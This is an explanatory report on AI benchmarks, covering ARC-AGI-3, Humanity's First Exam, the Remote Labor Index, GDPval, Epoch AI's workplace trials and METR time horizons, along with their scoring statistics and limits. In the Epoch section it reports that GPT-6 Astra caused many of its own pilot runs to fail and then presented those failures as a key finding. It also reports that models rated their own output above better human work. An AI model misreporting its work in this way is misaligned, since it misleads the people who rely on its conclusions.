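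A low action count can reflect good planning as well as fast learning. Once a model has worked out the rules, it can search at length for the shortest route without making a move. ARC Prize intends to measure both planning and exploration, but having people and models play each game twice could separate the two. The drop in actions from the first run to the second would estimate how many they had used for learning. ARC Prize already does something similar for people, comparing the best first attempts with the fewest actions a player who knows the game would need.

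The claim that the games predict something useful rests mostly on past results. ARC Prize argues that the first two tests signalled the arrival of reasoning models and then of capable coding agents, but two cases identified afterwards are weak evidence. However, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, while it was scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This is compatible with Chollet's view, since ARC Prize holds that models reason well where they have plenty of knowledge and a way to check their answers. Still, the low score was a poor guide to the model's ability in mathematics, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that the score was low largely because of missing memory.

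A claim about general learning ability would need evidence from outside the games. For example, ARC-AGI-3 scores might correlate more closely with how quickly models learn a newly invented programming language than with their scores on knowledge tests. ARC Prize's case does not yet include such correlations. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and is meant to require new ideas.

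The other open question is whether practice on similar games raised GPT-6 Astra's scores. Its results came about six months after the public games appeared, and ARC Prize's analysis does not rule out that OpenAI had trained it on imitations of them. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that such training could raise scores without improving anything else. Researchers could measure the effect by training an open model on thousands of imitation games, then testing it on the private games and on unfamiliar tasks of a completely different kind. If only the score on the private games rose, ARC-AGI-3 would have the weakness that Chollet designed the ARC tests to avoid.

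## Easy questions asked many times: Humanity's First Exam

ARC Prize runs each test once, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that the model can win those games, but not how often it would win them all again. Most benchmarks report only whether a model solves a task on one attempt, or its average over a few, but people who give a model routine work need to know whether it will get the work right every time.

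Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam (HFE) on 24 November 2026, naming it in contrast to Humanity's Last Exam. Most people find its questions easy, but each model has to answer them repeatedly and in several versions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports that the five best models get 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt. When they have to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, their average success rate falls to 85.8%.

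### What the exam contains

Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They added public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams to get 500 trial prompts, which they sorted into 23 basic skills. They then wrote new "seed" questions for each skill and kept those that met three requirements:

1. The question tests only one skill.
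2. At least one of five earlier models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts.
3. The task is easy to explain, people can solve it without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it would look absurd.

The team found 321 seeds that met all three. The final exam has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 *families* covering 20 skills. Each family consists of a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

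Google DeepMind published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private. It tested 18 models, including several each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some were their companies' strongest systems, and others were faster ones. It ran each model on every prompt six times, without web search or code.

### How to score repeated success

The exam's scoring builds on pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents. Programmers had long used pass@k, which requires only one success and makes sense when software tests can pick out the attempt that worked. A shop's customers can't choose the best of several conversations, so the shop needs all of them to go well.

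If a model tries a task n times and succeeds c times, Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures as follows, then average over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose a model answers an HFE prompt correctly in five of six attempts. Any four of those attempts include at least one correct answer, so pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the error, so pass^4 is 33%.

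The family versions apply the same idea to four related prompts. *Family pass^4* gives credit only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. *Family pass@4* gives credit if the model solves the family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

Humanity's First Exam uses the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 to judge whether models lack an ability or fail to use it consistently, but family pass@4 is too lenient to help much. In a group of twelve models from the three companies, every model scored at least 98.5% on it, so the gap is almost the same as 100% minus family pass^4. One success in several attempts is also weak evidence of ability, because a model that guesses among four colours has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries.

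### Whether errors cluster

Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any prompt correctly, and its errors are independent. It will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), and all 16 answers in a family right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶).

At the other extreme, a model might always fail the same 3% of prompts and never fail the rest, which would make its pass^4 on single prompts 97%. Its family pass^4 would be 88% if every failing prompt belonged to a different family, and 97% if the failing prompts filled whole families.

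The table compares published results with those expected if errors were independent. It includes GPT-4o's results on the retail part of τ-bench, where the agent handles orders and returns for a customer played by another model.

| Test and model | One attempt | Successes needed | Expected if errors were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFE, GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 16 | 70% | 92.4% |
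| HFE, top five models | 96% to 98% | 16 | 52% to 72% | 80.5% to 92.4% |
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o | 61% | 8 | 2% | just under 25% |

All the observed scores are well above what independent errors would produce, so the errors must cluster. The models fail often on some questions and are more reliable on the rest than their average scores suggest.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results show how strongly errors cluster. It got 2.2% of its answers wrong, equivalent to failing about 12 of the 544 prompts every time, and lost credit for about 10 of the 136 families. This is roughly what would happen if it always failed one variant in each of ten families, or if it failed each variant in those families about 30% of the time. The pass^4 score for single prompts can distinguish these cases, because it would be about 98% in the first and 94% in the second.

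Clustering also means that the family score overstates the model's reliability for someone who asks a mixture of questions. If a user picked 16 unrelated prompts at random from the exam, GPT-6.2 Astra would have only a 70% chance of getting them all right, the same as if its errors were independent. The family score has also been misread in the press in a way that understates the model's accuracy. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) writes that the best model fails about one easy question in thirteen, but that is the failure rate for families. On a single attempt, the model misses about one question in 45.

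With 136 families, the standard error of the top score is about 2.3 points. Google DeepMind calculates its error bars by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole families, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. This is the right method for prompts that come in related groups. The 12-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 80.5%, is too large to be due to chance, but a difference of three or four points might be. Scores for individual skills are much less precise because they rest on few families, such as two for causal reasoning and three for arithmetic.

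### Pictures, reasoning and people

Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Mistakes about position, direction or paths account for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. But 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include a picture, so visual errors would be common even if models handled pictures and text equally well. The models' error rate on prompts with pictures is about twice their rate on text-only prompts.

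The overall score therefore depends heavily on how well a model reads images. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, which presents its games as text, but scored only 73.7% on HFE's family pass^4. It may be less consistent than its rivals or worse at reading images. A company that uses models only for text would learn more from their scores on the 57 text-only families.

Letting models reason for longer helped far less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. This would make sense if models misread the picture at the start. If a model sees only four of the five mugs in a picture, reasoning further from that count won't correct it. On text, a model that works through the problem again has all the information it needs to find its mistake. Reasoning settings also affect the rankings, so a company that uses a model at a cheaper setting can't assume it will be as reliable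 as it was in the published results.

The questions are easy for people, but not trivial. Four people tried each seed, and the final exam includes only seeds that at least three of them answered correctly. According to Faisal, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that figure covers the 136 seeds in the exam, all four raters answered 86 of them correctly, and three of the four answered each of the other 50 correctly.

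The best models therefore make fewer mistakes than people on a single attempt, even though the selection rule favours people. The human figure can't be compared with family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers. Asking people the same question four times wouldn't be fair, since they would remember their first answer. A better comparison would give each person all four variants once, count the families they completed without a mistake, and score the models the same way.

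### Questions that models had already failed

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed, as Humanity's Last Exam did. Their filter is milder, since one wrong answer in 20 attempts is enough to keep a question, but it still makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions.

Suppose the team drafts 1,000 easy questions. Models never miss 900 of them and miss each of the other 100 on 10% of attempts, so the error rate over all the drafts is 1%. If five models make four attempts each, about 88 of those 100 questions will produce at least one error and stay in the exam, and the 900 will drop out. The exam's error rate is then 10%, ten times that of the drafts.

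The filter helps find weaknesses and separate models that would otherwise all score near 100%. But because of it, 92.4% is not an estimate of how reliable GPT-6.2 Astra is in everyday use. Estimating that would require a random sample of the simple requests people actually make, including the ones that models always get right.

The filter may also have affected the rankings. Two of the five models used to select seeds came from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6), and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). If newer models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took the top two places. Google DeepMind could measure this effect by scoring the models separately on seeds that only one company's models had failed.

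That result at least makes it unlikely that Google designed the exam to favour its own products, since its best model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third. However, Google sells some of the models under test and holds the private prompts, so outsiders have to trust that it won't train on them. Google is also running a contest until 15 December for everyday questions that current models get wrong, with $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise as prizes. Later versions of the exam may include questions from the contest, which would give those versions the same bias towards failures.

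Family scoring is also unusually sensitive to wrong answer keys. One wrong key makes an accurate model fail a whole family, so if 1% of the prompts had wrong keys, a model that answered every prompt correctly would score about 96%. The human raters checked the seeds, but a variant can introduce a new mistake or ambiguity. Wrong keys could also explain GPT-6.2 Astra's results, because a wrong key on one variant produces the same results as a model that always fails that variant.

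### Other ways to test consistency

Earlier tests usually repeated a question or varied it, but not both. Researchers vary questions partly to detect memorisation. For example, models did worse on newly written problems that resembled those in GSM8K. Kelly and colleagues know of no earlier benchmark that combined repetition and variation to test basic skills in both text and images.

Some tests of agents combine repeated runs with reworded instructions. In τ-bench, the simulated customer words the same request differently in each conversation, so pass^k reflects both the agent's randomness and its response to new wording. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds failures in the agent's tools, such as timeouts and incomplete replies. An agent that handles each problem separately may still fail when they occur together.

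*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliability should be measured separately from ability. It measures the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that always fails one variant of an HFE question is perfectly consistent on that variant by this measure, but gets no credit for the family. If a model always fails a task, users can give that task to a person, but if it fails occasionally, someone has to check every answer.

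To score an agent on reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", Rabanser and colleagues divide its accuracy on the new wording by its accuracy on the original, capping the result at 1. This can miss inconsistency that family scoring would catch. An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks in the original wording and a different set of 80 in the new wording scores a perfect 1, although it may solve as few as 60 tasks in both.

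Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks using their full set of twelve measures. They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more.

### From single questions to long tasks

Kelly and colleagues kept HFE to single questions so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or scaffold. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they may not predict reliability in longer work. An agent that has an independent 97% chance of success at each step and can't correct its mistakes is more likely than not to fail a 23-step task. Real agents can notice and repair some errors, though a mistake they miss may spoil everything that follows.

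Success rates on everyday agent tasks are much lower. In *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of ShellBench, a set of 100 chores such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. But these tasks involve cluttered folders, outdated records and sometimes planted malicious instructions, so the low score may not be due to small errors on easy steps.

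Researchers could test whether HFE predicts anything about such work by running the same models on both HFE and ShellBench, repeating each ShellBench task several times. If HFE measures a general kind of reliability, models with high family pass^4 scores should vary less from run to run on ShellBench than models with lower family pass^4 scores that complete the same share of ShellBench tasks on average.

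## Real paid work: the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's workplace tasks

Paid work is rarely like an exam question, which is usually short, includes everything needed to answer it, and can be graded with an answer key. One freelance client wanted three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts and a clean floor plan for an apartment, and supplied a scanned plan, some photographs and a few measurements. The designer had to choose materials, work out which dimensions mattered and produce more than twenty files. The client then had to decide whether they were good enough.

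Agent benchmarks resemble such work more than exams do, but they still cover little of it. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. The tasks were mostly about programming, while most employment and pay are in other kinds of work.

The apartment is one of 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark that compares AI agents' work with what professional freelancers produced for the same brief.

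### Buying finished work from freelancers

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, describe how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the benchmark:

1. Start from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance platform, and drop those that don't suit a standard test, such as work that requires conversation with the client.
2. Hire experienced freelancers in the remaining categories and buy samples of their past work. The team recruited 358 people, who supplied 550 projects at an average price of $41.
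3. Add a few dozen projects from outside Upwork's categories or from elsewhere on the internet, with the creators' permission.
4. Remove private details, discard incomplete or unsuitable projects, and put the rest into a common format.

Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the professional's finished work. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's categories, with a lot of video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. The team published ten projects and keeps the other 230 private.

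The median project cost $200 and took the freelancer 11.5 hours. The averages are much higher, at $633 and 28.9 hours, because a few projects were very large. The most expensive cost $22,500 and the longest took 450 hours. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, but the average time matches a separate sample of 275 Upwork jobs.

### How graders judge the work

The agent receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the graders can open. Three graders then compare its work with the professional's. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's does. The majority decides, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

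Graders forgive small flaws in the agent's version if the professional's version has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because almost all the work at launch was clearly unacceptable. If two graders each passed a random fraction *p* of the projects, they would agree on a fraction

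p² + (1 − p)²

Two graders who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time. The reported agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that graders can tell acceptable work from work that narrowly fails. At a pass rate of 41%, random graders would agree only about 52% of the time, so repeating the check on today's best agents would be far more informative.

A second exercise provides better evidence. Graders saw the work of two agents and picked the better one or called a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues use these comparisons to calculate a relative rating, which can detect progress among agents that fail nearly every project.

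The team also rechecked every pass. To look for wrongful failures, two authors regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found none, which puts the rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But the best agent at launch passed only 2.5% of projects. If graders had wrongly failed it on another 5% of projects, its true score would have been about three times as high, and 50 checks were too few to rule that out.

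### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent at launch was Manus, which completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). The weakest of the six agents completed two, so their ranking could easily be due to chance. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the benchmark's $143,991, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper ones.

Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Quality was poor in 46%. The successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

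The table shows the main results since then. The project counts assume that each score covers all 240 projects.

| Agent | Published | Automation rate | Projects completed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | By July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
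| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | By July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

The figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Staff at Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, managed the human grading. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an earlier score of 16.1% for Fable 5. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the score would have been 14.6% if the agent had failed all the remaining projects.

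Anthropic reported the 41.3% in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which listed Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each. With 240 projects, the 95% interval around 41.3% runs from roughly 35% to 48%, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. The best score has risen about sixteenfold in thirteen months.

Some of the earlier progress came from better test conditions. At launch, agents in Scale AI's scaffold had an hour per project by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to produce. By the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when needed, and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150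 for Fable 5 because that model costs more to run.

GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had these advantages, so the differences among them reflect the models more than the jump from Opus 4.6 does. Fable 5's larger budget may still have helped it.

### Replacing the graders with a model

Grading a single agent takes about 137 hours, because three graders each spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety tried to reduce this work with an automated judge, an agent that opens both the AI's work and the human professional's and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted the judge until it passed about the same share of four earlier agents' work as the human graders had (3.3%), then used it to grade two newer models.

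| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated both scores by a factor of two to three. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. It submitted an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D model in the right software, which agents are still poor at operating.

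The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, which is consistent with Hardt's argument for rankings. A developer could use such a judge to compare two versions of an agent, but it is unsuitable for estimating how much work AI can do.

### Why GDPval scores were so much higher

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also tests models on professional work, with very different results. From each of the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, OpenAI chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work, for a total of 44. Experienced professionals then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, 30 per occupation, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. OpenAI published a "gold" subset of 220, and expert graders rated 89% of those as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026),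 a benchmark of healthcare and finance work.

Professionals compare a model's work with that of a human expert in their occupation, without knowing which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, but that model completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index.

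Both results can be right, because the two benchmarks sample different work. GDPval's tasks lean towards writing, research and administration, which suit language models. RLI excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already complete many of those projects. Humanity's Last Exam dropped individual questions for being too easy. RLI didn't filter individual projects this way, but removing whole categories similarly lowers the average score.

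The kind of work seems to explain the difference better than its length does, although RLI's projects also take people more than twice as long. The Center for AI Safety found that, within RLI, agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. The agents could finish hours' worth of digital art or coding in minutes, but failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

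GDPval and RLI also set different standards. A GDPval grader may prefer a model's report even if both reports need corrections, while an RLI grader has to reject work that a client wouldn't accept. A few small omissions might therefore have little effect on a model's GDPval score but cause it to fail an RLI project.

OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval too. It agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them. Even a small loss of agreement can matter if the mistakes tend to favour one side. On RLI, the judge's mistakes mostly favoured the newest models, and agreement rates alone would not reveal such a bias.

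### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

A third approach is for an employer to give models its own tasks and grade the results as it would grade its staff's work. Epoch AI has an advantage in doing this because the people who wrote the standards also know what the work is for. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them.

Epoch AI expanded the trial that autumn to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received roughly the background information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

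People graded the results against a *rubric*, a list of requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A model that met every requirement would score 100%, and Epoch AI could safely give it the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if a person had submitted them.

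A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it missed may be the hardest or most important ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That mistake would mislead anyone who trusted the conclusion, however many other requirements the experiment met.

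The next round covered six models, including newer ones from both companies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason not to use them as graders.

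No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Before publishing the October results, it had dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that charting in its own work. If evaluators remove each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain, even as they take over more of the job. A fixed list that keeps the solved tasks would show this progress better.

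### A 17-point gap between equals

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the November round, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2's 82%. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An employer relying on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model, but Claude Fable 5.2 would leave people at Epoch AI with much less to correct.

This is evidence about the index's criterion validity. The index does seem to predict large differences between models. In October, the leading closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while models with downloadable weights, which generally rank lower, struggled even with those. But the index did not predict a substantial difference between two top models. One likely reason is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues point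 out, while the models Epoch AI tested had the most trouble with open-ended tasks.

With so few tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average difference over 11 tasks would be 30/√11, or about 9 points. The 95% interval around the 17-point gap would then run from about −1 to 35. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it would run from about 5 to 29. A single attempt per task also can't separate a model's usual performance from a lucky or unlucky run.

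Epoch AI's tasks also come from a single employer with particular tastes. For example, Epoch AI found a graph by Fable 5.1 too cluttered, but another organisation might have accepted it. A stronger test would have several employers grade the same models on their own tasks, then compare those grades with the models' scores on the general index, GDPval and RLI. The benchmark that best predicted the employers' grades would have the strongest evidence of criterion validity for office work.

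### Sampling from a list of jobs

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on RLI, so a claim about how well it does "work" depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If half the tasks in a job were like GDPval's and half were projects like RLI's, the model would do acceptable work on about 37% of them, assuming the two scores can be combined. If nine tenths were like GDPval's, the figure would be 64%.

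Benchmark makers can justify their mix of tasks by starting from a list that someone else compiled for another purpose. They then use every entry or a random sample, and weight the results by a measure such as wages or hours worked. Readers can then see what the benchmark leaves out, and the makers can't quietly skip occupations where models do badly.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) follows this approach. More than 250 industry experts helped write its 1,000-plus tasks, which span 55 subfields organised using the US government's classification of occupations. The benchmark covers only industries without physical work and uses tasks with verifiable outcomes. On the hardest tier, agents fully completed less than 1% of tasks on average.

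Such a low average leaves plenty of room for progress but does little to distinguish today's agents. The benchmark also covers many fields but has few tasks in each. A thousand tasks spread evenly over 55 subfields would give about 18 per subfield, and a score of 50% on 18 tasks has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Requiring verifiable outcomes also biases the selection of tasks, since it tends to exclude work that depends on a client's taste, which makes up much of RLI.

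A list of work activities can also be too general. O\*NET, the US database of occupations, includes activities as broad as "Read materials to determine needed actions". A benchmark could cover many such activities without covering many kinds of freelance work, so Mazeika and colleagues chose Upwork's categories instead.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes the same problem for AI research. The closest occupation in O\*NET is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI drafted its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research process. One category, for running experiments and systems, includes monitoring a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong.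 Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI might automate the task's parts at very different times.

They then rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a 4 means it does most of the task while a person supervises. The ratings are opinions rather than test results, but the list would help people interpret tests. If a coding score rises, a reader can use the list to see which parts of a researcher's job the benchmark covers. The list will need revision, as its authors acknowledge, because AI may change how research works. For example, AI systems may not need to write memos to each other.

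Even with a good list, benchmark makers have to decide which entries matter most. *JobBench* (2026) objects to choosing work by economic value alone, because that treats replacing people as the goal. It favours occupations whose workers want to hand over some of their tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that AI's effects are very uneven, so a test of the strongest models should concentrate on fields where those models can have the most impact.

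| Benchmark | Size | How its makers chose the work |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | Largest sectors of the US economy |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Over 1,000 tasks in 55 subfields | US classification of occupations |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects in 23 categories | Upwork's categories of freelance work |
| *JobBench* | 130 tasks in 35 occupations | Work that people want to delegate, in economically exposed jobs |
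| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | Fields where the strongest models could matter most |

These choices suit different purposes. GDPx leaves out government and real estate, so it can't support a claim about the whole economy, but it may be a better guide for a chip designer. None of the lists specifies which tasks to take from each occupation. If experts write or pick the tasks, they may favour ones that are self-contained and easy to explain. Drawing tasks at random from records of what a sample of workers did over a month would avoid this, but many of those tasks would involve confidential files and half-finished conversations.

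### Work without a client to talk to

RLI excludes a good deal of remote work for practical reasons. It leaves out tutoring and customer service because they require conversation, project management because it requires a team, and search-engine marketing because its results take time to appear. It also omits most legal categories to protect private information. Mazeika and colleagues note that an agent could complete every RLI project and still be worse than people at all of the excluded jobs.

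The remaining projects also leave out the conversation between freelancer and client. A freelancer who isn't sure what a client wants can ask, and can revise a draft after getting feedback. RLI's agents have to deliver a finished version, and the instructions at launch told them not to ask questions. The critic agent in the newer scaffold partly makes up for this, but it has access only to the brief, so it can't reveal preferences the client didn't state.

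This affects scores in both directions. The agents get no feedback that might have helped them fix nearly acceptable work, much as the coding models in METR's study could not respond to a maintainer's review. But they also get an unusually complete brief, because the team removed any project that needed outside information. The agents therefore don't have to work out what a vague client wants, which is often a large part of the job.

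A benchmark could restore the dialogue by having a person play the client and reveal certain preferences only when the agent asks about them. That would add hours of paid time to a test that is already expensive to grade. A language model could play the client more cheaply, as in τ-bench, but it might accept weaker work or state its preferences more clearly than people who hire freelancers do.

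## Scales with no top mark: task length and combined indices

A percentage score can't rise above 100%, so even the Remote Labor Index will saturate if agents keep improving. Some researchers therefore measure ability on scales with no maximum. METR's *time horizon* expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

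People use both scales mainly to judge how fast AI is improving. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". To support extrapolation, a scale has to measure how far apart models are as well as how they rank.

### The logistic curve

Both scales assume that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get harder. The model almost always solves tasks far below its ability, almost never solves tasks far above it, and solves half of those that match it exactly. The *logistic curve* describes this pattern:

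p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(θ − d)))

Here, p is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and β is a slope that sets how sharply success drops. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is 0 and p is 50%. The curve comes from item response theory. Educational test makers use this theory to estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties from the same answers.

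METR uses the logarithm of the time a person needs as the measure of difficulty, so each doubling of the time makes a task harder by the same amount. Suppose a model solves half of all one-hour tasks and has a slope of 0.8 per doubling. Its chance of solving a task that takes a person t minutes is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8(log₂ 60 − log₂ t)))

| Human time | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
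|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 83% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 17% |

This model's *50% horizon* is one hour. Setting p to 0.8 gives 0.8(log₂ 60 − log₂ t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so its 80% horizon is 1.73 doublings below an hour, or about 18 minutes. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of 67 seconds. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon may therefore be dependable only on tasks that take a person about a minute.

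### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR later enlarged the set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The measurement works as follows:

1. Collect self-contained tasks that a program can score as passed or failed. They range from about a second of human work to just under 30 hours.
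2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
3. If there are no usable timings, have a researcher or outside expert estimate the time.
4. Run the model on every task several times and record the successes.
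5. Fit a logistic curve to the results and find the task length at which it crosses 50%. Tasks from large groups of similar ones count for less.
6. Repeat the fit on many random redraws of the task groups, tasks and attempts, and use the spread of results as the error bar.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a horizon as the length of time an AI system can work alone. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

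This is the same clustering of errors that Humanity's First Exam revealed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured it across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

### From minutes to a working week

METR's January 2026 estimates show both how quickly horizons have grown and how uncertain they have become.

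| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
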